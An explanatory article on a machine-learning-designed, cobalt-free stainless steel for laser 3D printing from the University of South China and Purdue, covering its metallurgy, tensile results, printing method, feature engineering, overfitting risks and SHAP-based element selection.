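# The AI-designed rust-resistant steel for 3D printing from the University of South China and Purdue University

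## What was announced and the metallurgy needed to follow it

In March 2026, researchers at the University of South China in Hengyang and Purdue University in Indiana published the recipe for a new stainless steel for 3D printing. They chose the recipe with machine learning, software that finds patterns in earlier measurements and uses them to predict new ones. After printing and a single heat treatment of six hours at 480°C, samples of the steel withstood a pulling stress of 1,713 megapascals (MPa) and stretched by 15.5% before they broke. Ordinary structural steel breaks at roughly 400 to 550 MPa, so the new steel is three to four times as strong. In salt water, it corroded at 0.105 millimetres a year. The recipe includes no cobalt or molybdenum, two costly metals common in printable steels of this strength.

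The *International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing* published the paper on 31 March, under a title that begins *Interpretable machine learning integrated with physicochemical feature*. A physicochemical feature is a number computed for an alloy from properties of its elements, such as atomic radius. The journal issued a news release on 2 April, which Nanowerk reproduced as *Machine learning designs cheaper and rust-proof steel for 3D printing* (2026). Much of the later press coverage follows the release closely, so agreement between articles is weak evidence that anyone checked the results. "Rust-proof" is too strong, because a metal that loses a tenth of a millimetre a year is still rusting slowly.

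The paper has seven authors: Yating Luo, Tao Zhu, Cunliang Pan, Xu Ben, Xudong An, Xiaoming Wang and Hongmei Zhu. *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, lists Luo, Pan, Ben, An and Hongmei Zhu at the University of South China and Wang at Purdue, but omits Tao Zhu. It names the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state body that pays for basic research, as the funder.

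At least five of the seven authors therefore work in Hengyang. They include the first and last authors, who in this field are usually the person who did most of the work and the head of the group. Manufactur3D's *University of South China Develops AI-Designed Steel for 3D Printing* (2026) also credits the steel to the Chinese university, in collaboration with Purdue. Neither article specifies which institution did the modelling, the printing or the testing.

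The University of South China is easy to confuse with the South China University of Technology, a separate institution in Guangzhou that also does steel research. For example, *Towards ultra-high strength dual-phase steel with excellent damage tolerance*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, examines how the share of hard crystal in a steel affects its resistance to damage, and some of that work was done at the Guangzhou university. The new 3D-printing steel is a separate project by other researchers.

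### What is in the steel

An alloy is a metal that contains two or more elements in chosen proportions. Steel is an alloy of iron, a little carbon, and usually several other elements. Metallurgists write an alloy's recipe as a string of chemical symbols and percentages by weight, with the main metal first and without a number. The new steel is Fe-15Cr-3.2Ni-0.8Mn-0.6Cu-0.56Si-0.4Al-0.16C. The right-hand column of the table below gives the textbook role of each element in steels of this type.

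| Element | Percent by weight | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Iron (Fe) | about 79 | the base metal |
| Chromium (Cr) | 15 | forms the surface film that slows rust |
| Nickel (Ni) | 3.2 | favours the softer crystal form, austenite; joins with aluminium in tiny particles |
| Manganese (Mn) | 0.8 | binds stray sulphur; favours austenite |
| Copper (Cu) | 0.6 | forms tiny strengthening particles |
| Silicon (Si) | 0.56 | takes oxygen out of the melt; strengthens the iron crystal a little |
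| Aluminium (Al) | 0.4 | takes oxygen out of the melt; joins with nickel |
| Carbon (C) | 0.16 | hardens the steel |

Chromium makes steel stainless. When a steel contains at least about 10.5% chromium, the chromium at its surface reacts with oxygen to form a film a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. The film keeps water and salt away from the iron and grows back after a scratch.

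Chromium protects steel from rust only where enough of it stays dissolved in the iron. Carbon bonds strongly with chromium, and the two can form hard particles called carbides. According to the journal's release on Nanowerk, carbides draw chromium out of the surrounding metal, and corrosion starts in the depleted zones. Carbon is also the cheapest way to harden steel, so anyone designing a strong stainless steel that contains carbon has to deal with the conflict between hardness and corrosion resistance.

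### Martensite, austenite, precipitates and tempering

Steels with the same composition can be soft or very hard, because strength depends on how the atoms are arranged as well as on which atoms are present. Iron atoms form a regular crystal whose pattern changes with temperature. Above about 900°C, pure iron takes a form called austenite, in which the atoms sit at the corners of a cube and the centre of each face. Austenite is fairly soft and can hold a good deal of carbon in the gaps between its atoms. At lower temperatures, the atoms sit at the corners and in the middle of the cube, which leaves almost no room for carbon.

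If the steel cools slowly, the carbon has time to move out of the way and form carbides. If it cools fast, the carbon stays where it is, and the iron atoms shift together, each by less than the distance to its neighbour, into a strained version of the low-temperature crystal with the carbon trapped inside. This strained crystal, called martensite, is the main reason a quenched blade is hard. With as much chromium as the new steel contains, cooling in air is often fast enough to form martensite, so the steel does not need to be quenched in water.

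The change from austenite to martensite is seldom complete. Nickel, manganese and carbon all stabilize austenite, and where they are concentrated, small pockets of it can survive down to room temperature. Printed steel has many such places because the last liquid to freeze contains more of these elements than the first. In a thesis on two tool steels printed with a laser and blown powder, Amirabdollahian found martensite with about 10% austenite by volume, which had survived at the boundaries of the tiny cells that formed as the metal froze. Those tool steels contain more carbon than the new steel, so the 10% figure does not apply to it, but austenite can survive in the new steel by the same mechanism.

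Metal bends when line-shaped faults in its crystals, called dislocations, move under load. At a dislocation, a row of atoms fails to match up. The fault travels through the crystal much as a ruck travels across a carpet, shifting it by one atomic step at a time. Anything that stops dislocations from travelling makes the metal stronger. Martensite is strong because it is crowded with dislocations that hinder one another, and because its trapped carbon hinders them too.

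Precipitates, which are particles of a second substance that form inside the solid metal, also block dislocations. In the new steel they are a few nanometres across and consist of copper or of nickel with aluminium. They form because hot iron can dissolve more copper than cool iron can. Rapid cooling traps the surplus atoms in solution. When the steel is later warmed just enough for these atoms to move a few nanometres, they gather into many very small clusters. Many small particles block dislocations better than a few large ones because the gaps between them are narrower.

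Tempering, in which hardened steel is held at a moderate temperature for some hours, supplies that warmth. It also lets some of the carbon move out of its strained positions and relieves the stress left by rapid cooling, making the steel less brittle. If the steel is held too long or too hot, large particles grow as small ones dissolve, and the steel softens. Tempering mostly makes plain carbon steels weaker but able to stretch further before breaking. In the new steel, it raised tensile strength by about 30% over the freshly printed metal and roughly doubled elongation.

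### How a tensile test gives the three figures

The strength and stretch figures all come from one simple experiment. A machine grips both ends of a sample with a narrow middle section and pulls them slowly apart, while instruments record the force *F* and the length *L* of a marked stretch of the narrow part. Engineers divide the force by the sample's original cross-section *A*₀ to get the stress, and the change in length by the original length *L*₀ to get the strain:

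stress = *F* / *A*₀  strain = (*L* − *L*₀) / *L*₀

A stress of one megapascal is one newton on each square millimetre. At 1,713 MPa, a wire of the new steel with a cross-section of one square millimetre would hold up about 175 kilograms.

At first the sample behaves like a stiff spring. Stress and strain rise in proportion, and the sample returns to its original length if the machine releases it. Then dislocations begin to move in large numbers, and part of the stretch becomes permanent. The stress at which this starts is the yield strength. Because the start is gradual in many steels, testers usually define yield strength as the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.2%. This is often the figure that matters most to a designer, because a landing-gear strut that has permanently bent has failed even if it hasn't broken.

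Past the yield point, the metal keeps hardening as it stretches, and the force keeps rising. The highest stress it reaches is the tensile strength. A ductile sample then starts to thin at one spot, a stage called necking, and the force drops until the sample breaks there. The tester fits the two halves together and measures the permanent gain in length. The elongation is this gain as a percentage of the original length. For example, a marked length of 25 millimetres that stretches to 28.9 millimetres has an elongation of about 15.5%.

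*AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, an article on the investor site Securities.io that quotes the paper, gives all three results with their spreads: a tensile strength of 1,713 ± 17 MPa, a yield strength of 1,502 ± 33 MPa and an elongation of 15.5 ± 0.7%. Comparing elongations between laboratories requires caution because much of the late stretching happens in the neck, so a short sample gives a higher percentage than a long one of the same steel.

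### Why strength usually costs stretch

Ductility, the ability to stretch without breaking, depends on dislocations moving, whereas strength comes from stopping them. This is the main reason for the trade-off between the two, and a second reason involves necking.

Suppose that one spot on the sample happens to thin slightly before the rest. The stress there goes up, since the same force now acts on less metal. If stretching has also hardened that spot enough to make up for the lost thickness, the next bit of stretching happens elsewhere and the sample stays even. If not, the spot goes on thinning and the sample soon breaks. The tipping point comes when the rate of hardening falls to the level of the stress itself:

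dσ/dε = σ

Here σ is the true stress (force divided by the cross-section at that moment) and ε is the true strain (the sum of all the small stretches, each divided by the length at that moment). To avoid necking, a steel at a stress of 400 MPa has to strengthen by at least 4 MPa for every further 1% of stretch, and a steel at 1,700 MPa by at least 17 MPa. Strong steels often neck early because they have used up most of their capacity to harden before they reach such high stresses. Metallurgists therefore like to keep a little austenite in a strong steel. Under strain it can turn into martensite, which adds hardening late in the test, when the steel's other hardening is running out.

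The trade-off between strength and plasticity is familiar across the field. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review ways to reduce it in steels for aircraft landing gear, crankshafts and fasteners in *Physical Metallurgy and Mechanical Properties of Ultrahigh Strength Steels*. Engineers must typically balance the two properties rather than combine them, according to Purdue University's *Treatment creates steel alloys with superior strength and plasticity*, which covers a separate project on a nuclear-industry steel called T-91.

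The trade-off between strength and ductility has exceptions. City University of Hong Kong's *Low-cost Steel with Exceptionally High Strength, Ductility, and Toughness* (2025) describes a steel with a tensile strength of 1,670 MPa and an elongation of 30.7%, about twice the stretch of the new steel at nearly the same strength. It is a high-carbon, low-alloy steel that gets its properties from a conventional sequence of heat treatments rather than from 3D printing. The new steel's combination of 1,713 MPa and 15.5% is therefore not a record for steel in general. The case for it is that it reaches such figures in a metal that is printed, stainless and fairly cheap.

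### Two ways to print steel with a laser

The team printed the steel by laser-directed energy deposition (LDED), which works a little like welding:

1. A laser melts a small pool on the surface of a metal plate.
2. A nozzle around the beam blows metal powder into the pool, carried by a gas that also keeps air away.
3. The laser and nozzle move on, and the pool behind them freezes into a raised track.
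4. Overlapping tracks make up a layer, after which the head rises and starts on the next.

A laboratory LDED machine for stainless steel might use a 1.5-kilowatt laser, powder grains about 75 micrometres (0.075 millimetres) across and a travel speed of 8 millimetres a second. LDED builds quickly and can add metal to an existing part, which makes it useful for repairs. It leaves a rough surface that usually needs machining.

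Laser powder bed fusion (LPBF) starts with the powder already in place:

1. A blade spreads a layer of powder, typically a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, over a plate in a chamber of inert gas.
2. Moving mirrors steer a fine laser beam across it and melt the outline and interior of one slice of the part.
3. The plate drops by the thickness of one layer and the blade spreads fresh powder.
4. When the last slice is done, an operator digs the finished part out of the loose powder.

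LPBF can make finer detail, such as narrow internal channels, but the part has to fit inside the chamber.

The two methods also cool the metal differently. An LPBF melt pool is perhaps a tenth or two of a millimetre wide, and the solid metal under it draws off the heat almost at once, so it typically cools at a hundred thousand to ten million degrees a second. LDED puts more heat into a much larger pool, which usually cools at thousands or tens of thousands of degrees a second. Slower cooling gives coarser crystals and more time for elements to separate as the metal freezes. In both processes each new layer reheats the ones below it, but in LDED the heat reaches deeper and lasts longer, so the lower layers undergo a rough, unplanned tempering while the part is still being built.

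Steels vary even when made by the same method. *Martensitic steels via laser powder-based additive manufacturing* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a review of both processes, found that the reported strength and ductility of such steels differ considerably between studies, especially before heat treatment.

Accounts of the new steel disagree about which printing method the team used. *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI* twice gives it as LPBF. The journal's release says LDED and includes a photograph of an LDED machine from the paper. The paper's own diagram of the project, which Manufactur3D reprints and describes, also shows LDED as the printing step, followed by tempering and tests. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* says the team printed by LDED, but adds an unsourced remark about tests on LPBF printers. The diagram shows that the team used LDED, and LPBF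 looks like a reporter's mistake. The mistake matters because the same powder printed by LPBF might not form the same crystals or have the same strength.

### The problem the team set out to solve

Most metals used in today's 3D printers predate 3D printing. The stainless steel 316L, the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V and the nickel alloy Inconel 718 all date from decades when factories cast, forged or rolled their metal. The strongest printable steels have a similar history. According to the release on Nanowerk, they need large amounts of cobalt, molybdenum or nickel, the printed parts must go through several rounds of heat treatment, and they often still corrode easily.

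The compositions of existing steels support the complaint about cost. Maraging steels, which get their strength from precipitates in a martensite with almost no carbon, are a popular choice for printing, and a standard grade contains about 18% nickel, 9% cobalt and 5% molybdenum. AerMet 100, an aircraft steel, has roughly 13% cobalt and 11% nickel. The new steel has only 3.2% nickel. AerMet 100 is also not stainless, as it has only about 3% chromium, and researchers are still studying its sensitivity to the environment. *Influence of isothermal tempering on microstructures and hydrogen-environmentally embrittlement susceptibility* deals with printed AerMet 100 and the danger that hydrogen makes load-bearing aircraft parts brittle in sea air.

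The criticism of poor corrosion resistance applies less to some competing steels. Stainless versions of maraging steel exist, and researchers at Beihang University, Tsinghua University and the China Iron and Steel Research Institute Group have printed one by LDED. *Achieving High-Performance Laser-Directed Energy Deposited Fe–Cr–Ni–Co–Mo Maraging Stainless Steel* describes the family as already widely used in aerospace and pressure vessels, partly because it resists corrosion well. Engineers could therefore already print a strong, rust-resistant steel, but this one contains cobalt and molybdenum, which are expensive. The Hengyang team wanted a steel that did without these elements and needed only a single, short heat treatment.

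## From steel recipes to 81 features and a predictive model

The design started from steels that others had already made and tested. According to Manufactur3D's description of the team's project diagram, the first stage is a dataset of high-strength steel compositions and the physicochemical features computed from them. In the second, the team screened the features in three steps and built models that predict tensile strength, yield strength and elongation.

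In a dataset like this, each row usually describes one sample, with its recipe, heat treatment and tensile test results. A predictive model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer changes those numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the measured results. The trained model can estimate the strength of a recipe that nobody has made. An estimate takes a fraction of a second, whereas printing, tempering and testing a sample takes days, so a team can compare thousands of recipes before printing one.

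### The dataset and the type of model

Press accounts of the paper leave out the facts a reader would need to judge the models. Manufactur3D, *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* and *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI* don't give the number of steels in the dataset, the studies they came from, the type of model or the size of its errors.

Manufactur3D reports that the data are specific to LDED. If every row comes from an LDED print, the dataset is probably small, since few laboratories print very strong steels this way and each tests only a handful of recipes. For comparison, in a study of other alloys, *Machine learning descriptors for predicting the high temperature oxidation*, Bejjipurapu, Strachan and colleagues (2025) started with 408 measurements on 145 compositions from 68 published sources. Limiting the data to tests between 900 and 1,000°C left only 77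 compositions. *Experimentally validated and empirically compared machine learning approach for predicting yield strength* (2023) drew on about 75 publications to cover a single family of printed alloys, made from cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel.

*MechProNet* (2022), a benchmark that covers many printed metals and machines, found that random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks predicted mechanical properties best. Random forests and gradient boosting usually consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts samples by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a steel has more than 12% chromium. It predicts a new steel's strength by averaging the strengths of the training samples in the same group. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random selection of training samples. Gradient boosting adds trees one at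 a time to correct the remaining errors.

A standard random forest averages strengths from its training data, so it can never predict a strength above that of the strongest steel in the data. If the Hengyang team used one, its dataset must already have contained a steel at least as strong as the prediction for the new steel. A neural network can predict strengths beyond those in its data, but there are no measurements in that range to constrain its predictions.

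### How element properties become alloy features

Manufactur3D mentions atomic radius, electron behaviour and acoustic velocity among the 81 features. Acoustic velocity is the speed of sound in the pure element, which is high in stiff, light solids. These are properties of single elements, and the model needs numbers for whole alloys. The simplest conversion is a composition-weighted mean, in which each element counts according to its share of the atoms:

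x̄ = Σ *cᵢxᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the fraction of atoms that are element *i*, *xᵢ* is that element's value for the property, and Σ means a sum over all the elements.

The fractions are based on numbers of atoms rather than weight, so the recipe must first be converted. The conversion divides each weight percentage by the element's atomic weight, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Carbon makes up 0.16% of the new steel's weight but about 0.7% of its atoms, because a carbon atom weighs about a fifth as much as an iron atom.

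A mean hides how much the atoms differ from one another. The usual measure of that is atomic size mismatch, δ:

δ = √[ Σ *cᵢ* (1 − *rᵢ* / r̄)² ]

Here *rᵢ* is the radius of element *i* and r̄ is the composition-weighted mean radius. The table shows both formulas worked out for the new steel. The radii it uses, in picometres (trillionths of a metre), are values alloy researchers commonly use with this formula, and the team's may differ slightly.

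| Element | Fraction of atoms, *c* | Radius, *r* (pm) | *c* × *r* (pm) | *c*(1 − *r*/r̄)², in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.774 | 124.1 | 96.05 | 0.0 |
| Chromium | 0.157 | 124.9 | 19.61 | 6.9 |
| Nickel | 0.030 | 124.6 | 3.74 | 0.5 |
| Manganese | 0.008 | 135.0 | 1.08 | 62.0 |
| Copper | 0.005 | 127.8 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| Silicon | 0.011 | 115.3 | 1.27 | 55.0 |
| Aluminium | 0.008 | 143.2 | 1.15 | 190.1 |
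| Carbon | 0.007 | 77.3 | 0.54 | 994.8 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 124.1 | 1,314 |

The mean radius is 124.1 picometres. The mismatch is the square root of 0.001314, which is 0.036, or 3.6%.

The mean atomic radius is of little use by itself because it is close to the radius of iron for almost any steel. A simplified maraging steel with 18% nickel, 9% cobalt, 5% molybdenum and 68% iron by weight has a mean radius of 124.6 picometres. However, its mismatch is only 1.7%, less than half that of the new steel. Mismatch is also physically linked to strength, because an atom of the wrong size strains the crystal around it and dislocations move less easily through strained crystal.

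But three quarters of the new steel's total in the last column comes from carbon. Without carbon, the mismatch would be 1.8% instead of 3.6%. The formula fits alloys in which every atom takes a regular place in the crystal, so that a small atom leaves slack around it. Carbon atoms in steel sit in the gaps between iron atoms and push them apart, so the 3.6% describes this crystal poorly. A model can still use the number because it rises and falls with the carbon content, but then it largely measures carbon content.

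Researchers have other ways to condense a property into one number. Bejjipurapu and colleagues computed seven weighted means for each of their alloys, and for six properties they took the gap between the highest and lowest values among the alloy's elements. Applying several formulas to each property multiplies the number of features. For instance, 27 properties and three formulas would give 81, although the press accounts don't explain how the South China and Purdue team arrived at its number.

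According to *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted. This One Was Designed with AI*, the variables included how the elements affect the metal during printing. Atomic radius and the speed of sound in a pure element don't depend on the printer, so any information about printing in the models must come from extra inputs or from the measured samples, which were LDED prints.

### Screening the features

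All features of this kind are calculated from the recipe, so they overlap heavily. An alloy of eight elements has only seven independent amounts, since the eighth element makes up the remainder. Eighty-one weighted means for that alloy would hold no more information than those seven amounts. Screening removes the near-duplicates and the features that don't improve the predictions.

Manufactur3D mentions three steps without naming them. In earlier alloy studies that screened in three steps, the usual sequence was correlation, stepwise elimination and exhaustive search. The team may have followed it, but that is a guess from the method's history. It works like this:

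1. **Correlation.** The computer calculates how closely each pair of features rises and falls together across the dataset. The usual measure, Pearson's *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the points for two features lie exactly on a rising straight line. With 81 features, there are 3,240 pairs. Where *r* is above a chosen limit, often 0.9 or 0.95, or below its negative, the researchers keep whichever feature is more closely related to strength.
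2. **Stepwise elimination.** The computer trains a model on the remaining features and finds the one whose removal harms the predictions least. It drops that feature, trains the model again and repeats the process until the predictions start to get clearly worse.
3. **Exhaustive search.** The computer trains a model on every possible combination of the features that are left, and the researchers choose the combination with the smallest error.

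The exhaustive search has to come last because 81 features can form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations. Testing them all at a million models a second would take 77 billion years. Ten features form only 1,023 combinations, which a laptop can test in minutes.

The earlier steps can discard useful features. Stepwise elimination may drop a feature that helps only in combination with one already removed. Correlation screening can also distort how the model is interpreted. For example, if acoustic velocity and stiffness rise and fall together in the dataset and the researchers keep only acoustic velocity, any later analysis of the model would attribute to acoustic velocity an effect that may belong to stiffness. This includes the SHAP analysis that the team used to choose elements.

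At least one comparison favoured a different selection method. *Interpretable Machine Learning for High-Strength High-Entropy Alloy Design* (2024) deals with alloys that contain several metals in large amounts. No single physical feature correlated strongly with yield strength, so a model needed several at once. The researchers trained models on nine sets of features from different selection methods, and a genetic algorithm produced the best set. A genetic algorithm starts with many random sets, keeps the better ones, swaps features between them and makes occasional random changes. It has an advantage over stepwise elimination because a feature can come back after it has dropped out.

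Researchers in the field now commonly select features and then explain the model. *Deciphering the strength-ductility trade-off in (CuNiMn)-X alloys via interpretable machine learning* (2026), for example, applies a similar approach to alloys of copper, nickel and manganese.

### Why the team chose physicochemical features

The most direct approach is to train a model on the recipe and processing conditions alone. According to *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, which summarizes the paper's argument, such a model needs a very good dataset. Intermediate variables between the recipe and the steel's properties reduce that need. They can come from physical metallurgy, computed phase diagrams (CALPHAD) or the properties of the elements. The team chose element properties because it thought strong, ductile steels contain too many interacting elements for physical metallurgy or CALPHAD to guide the model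 easily.

One example from physical metallurgy supports the team's argument. A textbook formula estimates the temperature at which cooling austenite starts to turn into martensite:

*M*ₛ (°C) = 539 − 423 C − 30.4 Mn − 17.7 Ni − 12.1 Cr − 7.5 Mo

Each symbol on the right stands for the element's percentage by weight. For the new steel, the formula gives about 209°C, which suggests that most of the austenite will have changed by the time the metal cools to room temperature. That number would be a more informative model input than an average atomic radius. But metallurgists fitted the formula to steels with less than about 5% chromium, and the new steel contains 15%, so the result could be very inaccurate.

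CALPHAD covers more elements, but it assumes the metal has unlimited time to reach its lowest-energy state. The software stores a mathematical description of the energy of each crystal form, then finds the mixture of forms with the lowest total energy for a given recipe and temperature. Printed steel cools far too fast for its atoms to reach that arrangement, which is why martensite forms.

The objection to CALPHAD is weaker for tempering, because six hours at 480°C gives atoms time to move short distances. A CALPHAD calculation can estimate how much copper the iron can still dissolve at that temperature, and the rest is available to form precipitates. An average atomic radius doesn't provide that estimate. Copper atoms are only about 3% larger than iron atoms, and a model couldn't tell from that difference that copper leaves the iron and forms particles.

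Bejjipurapu and colleagues tested how much such specific information helps in predicting the weight alloys gain from oxidation in a day at about 1,000°C. Seventeen features described the metal, using the weighted means and gaps mentioned earlier and four values from CALPHAD. Another 11 described the oxide predicted to grow on the metal, such as its volume compared with the metal it replaces. Models with the oxide features had an average test error of 5.78 milligrams per square centimetre and were significantly more accurate than models with only the metal features. Oxidation is a different problem from strength, but the new steel also depends on what forms in or on the metal during processing, which general averages describe poorly.

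The 81 features all come from the recipe, so they add no new information, but they can make the pattern easier to find with few samples. Suppose only three steels in a dataset contain cobalt. A model that takes the percentage of each element as a separate input has only those three samples from which to learn cobalt's effect. A model that takes average atomic radius and electron count can also use what it has learned from nickel and iron, whose atoms are similar to cobalt's. This works well only when similar atoms have similar effects in steel.

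The features also cannot represent heat treatment. A freshly printed sample of the new steel and a tempered one have the same recipe and therefore the same values for all 81 features, yet tempering raised the tensile strength by about 30%. No model could predict both strengths from those features alone. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* reports that the team's later search with NSGA-III adjusted the heat treatment as well as the amounts of the elements. To guide that search on strength, the models must have taken the heat-treatment settings as additional inputs.

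Studies of other steels confirm that processing belongs among the inputs. *Target driven design of high strength yet corrosion resistant*, which covers steels with a moderate amount of manganese, found that the heating temperature used to form austenite was the key factor for both mechanical properties and corrosion. *Additive manufacturing metallurgy guided machine learning design* notes that 3D-printed parts generally don't go through the rolling or forging that can reshape a metal's crystals, so their performance depends mostly on composition and on the heating and cooling during the print. That study brought the metallurgy of printing into the design of its model.

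In their review, *Advances in machine learning- and artificial intelligence-assisted material design of steels*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023) take a position closer to the Hengyang team's. They consider machine learning's main advantage over physical modelling to be that it gets around the complicated mechanisms inside a material. This helps when the mechanisms are too hard to calculate, but it also makes the model more dependent on its data, which is a drawback if the dataset is small.

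Training the same type of model on the same steels, once with only the recipe and processing conditions and once with the physicochemical features added, would show whether the features improve predictions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for High-Strength High-Entropy Alloy Design*, the recipe and processing conditions predicted yield strength reasonably well, and adding physical features improved the predictions. This result supports adding features to the recipe more strongly than it supports replacing the recipe with them. The press accounts give no such comparison for the new steel.

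### Overfitting and how to test for it

A model with many inputs and few samples can overfit, meaning that it matches its training data by coincidence and then fails on new steels. The simplest such model multiplies each of the 81 features by an adjustable number and adds the results to an adjustable constant, which makes 82 adjustable numbers. If the features are independent of one another, it can exactly reproduce the strengths of up to 82 steels, even if the measured strengths are replaced with random numbers.

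Screening reduces the number of inputs, but it can also overfit. If the 81 features for 50 steels were just random numbers, about four features on average would still pass the standard 5% significance test for a correlation with strength, and the chance that at least one would pass is 98%. An exhaustive search adds to the problem because the best of a thousand combinations scores well partly because of luck.

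The standard safeguard is to keep some samples out of training and measure the model's errors on those. In cross-validation, the computer divides the dataset into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats the process until each part has served as the test. Researchers have to screen the features within each round, using only the training samples. If they choose the features using the whole dataset before splitting it, the test samples influence the model, and the errors look smaller than they should.

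A random split can also mislead when many samples come from the same few studies. Suppose 20 studies each supply ten samples of one recipe with different heat treatments, and the computer randomly sets aside 40 of the 200 samples for testing. The chance that a given test sample has no other sample from its study in the training data is less than one in a million. Samples from the same study share a powder, printer and testing machine, and all 81 of their features are identical. The features can therefore identify the study. A model can score well by giving each test sample roughly the strength of the training samples from its study, without having found any general link between elements and strength.

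A stricter test holds out whole studies at a time, so that every test steel comes from a laboratory absent from the training data. This is much closer to the real task, because a newly designed steel has no steels from the same study in the training data. The errors are usually larger, and they are the relevant ones for a model meant to invent recipes.

Very high scores therefore need checking. Bejjipurapu and colleagues cite an earlier neural network that predicted the oxidation of alloys from composition, temperature and exposure time, with a correlation above 0.999 between its predictions and the measurements. Measurements of one alloy at successive times lie on a smooth curve, so a model trained on some points of the curve and tested on others only has to interpolate. A high score on such a test would not show that the model could predict the curve of an alloy absent from its training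 data.

The spread of the data affects scores as well. Researchers often report *R*², which compares a model's errors with those from simply guessing the average every time:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An error in megapascals is easier to interpret than *R*², which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always guesses the average. If the strengths in a dataset have a standard deviation of 300 MPa, an *R*² of 0.95 still corresponds to a typical error of about 67 MPa, which is about four times the spread of ±17 MPa in the measured tensile strength of the new steel.

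Making a new alloy and testing it avoids the problem of companions. *Experimentally validated and empirically compared machine learning approach for predicting yield strength* compares its best model's predictions with the measured yield strengths of two alloys the team printed by laser metal deposition, another name for LDED. The team also made a separate estimate by adding up the known sources of strength in the metal. Comparing the model with this estimate is valuable because a machine-learning model is worth the trouble only if it is more accurate than the calculation metallurgists could already make, or as accurate with less information.

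The Hengyang team also made and tested the steel its software had selected. Manufactur3D reports that the tests confirmed the predictions, but it doesn't give the predicted values. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* claims that they "matched exactly". It attributes 1,713 MPa to the AI model, but it also gives 1,713 ± 17 MPa as the strength of the printed and tempered steel, so it may have mistaken the measured value for the prediction. An exact match would be a coincidence anyway, because strength varies between samples. Without the predicted value, readers can't judge how accurate the model was. If it had predicted 1,500 MPa, it would have been off by 213 MPa, and a reporter could still have written that the tests confirmed a very strong steel.

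Among thousands of candidate recipes, those with the highest predicted strength tend to include ones whose strength the model overestimates, so the real samples are often weaker than predicted. A close match between predicted and measured strength would therefore be better evidence for the model on a recipe chosen this way than on a random one, though it would still cover only one recipe. A chart caption in Manufactur3D mentions three samples optimized by machine learning, so the team may have tested more than one recipe or printer setting, but the caption gives no predicted strengths to compare with the measurements.

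## How the software chose the recipe and the heat treatment

A trained model can estimate the strength of any recipe, but someone still has to choose which recipes to try. According to *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel*, the Hengyang team first chose the elements using SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The team then set the amount of each element and the heat treatment with NSGA-III, an algorithm that searches for the best compromises among several goals.

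### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally and help one another. In 2017 the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning in general. The model's inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one sample and its average prediction, known as the baseline.

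Here is an invented example with two inputs. Suppose the baseline is 1,300 MPa. For one particular steel, the copper content alone would add 100 MPa to the prediction and the aluminium content alone would add 60. Together they add 240, which is 80 more than the sum of their separate effects. To share out that extra 80, SHAP brings in the inputs in every possible order, notes what each one adds when it arrives, and takes the average:

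| Order | Copper adds (MPa) | Aluminium adds (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper first | 100 | 140 |
| Aluminium first | 180 | 60 |
| Average (the SHAP share) | 140 | 100 |

The shares add up to 240, so the baseline plus the shares gives the model's prediction of 1,540 MPa. The same holds for any number of inputs. The general formula for the share φ of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

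*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The right-hand bracket is how much the prediction changes when input *i* is added to *S*. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, as in the table.

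The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so going through all of them is infeasible with 81 inputs. Researchers instead estimate the shares from a sample of the sets or, for models built from decision trees, use a shortcut that doesn't require going through every set.

Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the usual way to calculate *v*(*S*) is to fill each gap with values from other steels in the dataset, run the model on every version and average the results. This causes trouble when the inputs depend on one another, as physicochemical features do.

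### The elements that came out

One steel's shares reveal little about steels in general, so researchers calculate the shares for every sample and plot them together. *MechProNet* includes such a plot for the yield strength of printed metals. Each dot is one input of one sample. Its horizontal position shows how far that input raised or lowered the prediction, and its colour shows whether the input's value was high or low. Readers can therefore see whether high values of an input tend to raise or lower the prediction, and by how much. In *MechProNet*'s data, being a maraging steel called M300 and being heat-treated after printing both raised the predicted yield strength far above the average.

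According to Manufactur3D, the team's project diagram names copper, aluminium, nickel and chromium among the key elements that SHAP identified for the new steel. The recipe also contains iron, carbon, manganese and silicon, but nearly all steels contain those, so the four named elements are what set it apart from ordinary steel.

The description of the diagram doesn't specify whether each element raised or lowered the predictions. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* reports that the team combined the SHAP results with its evaluation criteria to find elements that can improve both strength and ductility. If all four were among those elements, more of each should have raised both predictions over at least part of the range in the data. Chromium may have been included regardless, since steel needs enough of it to be stainless.

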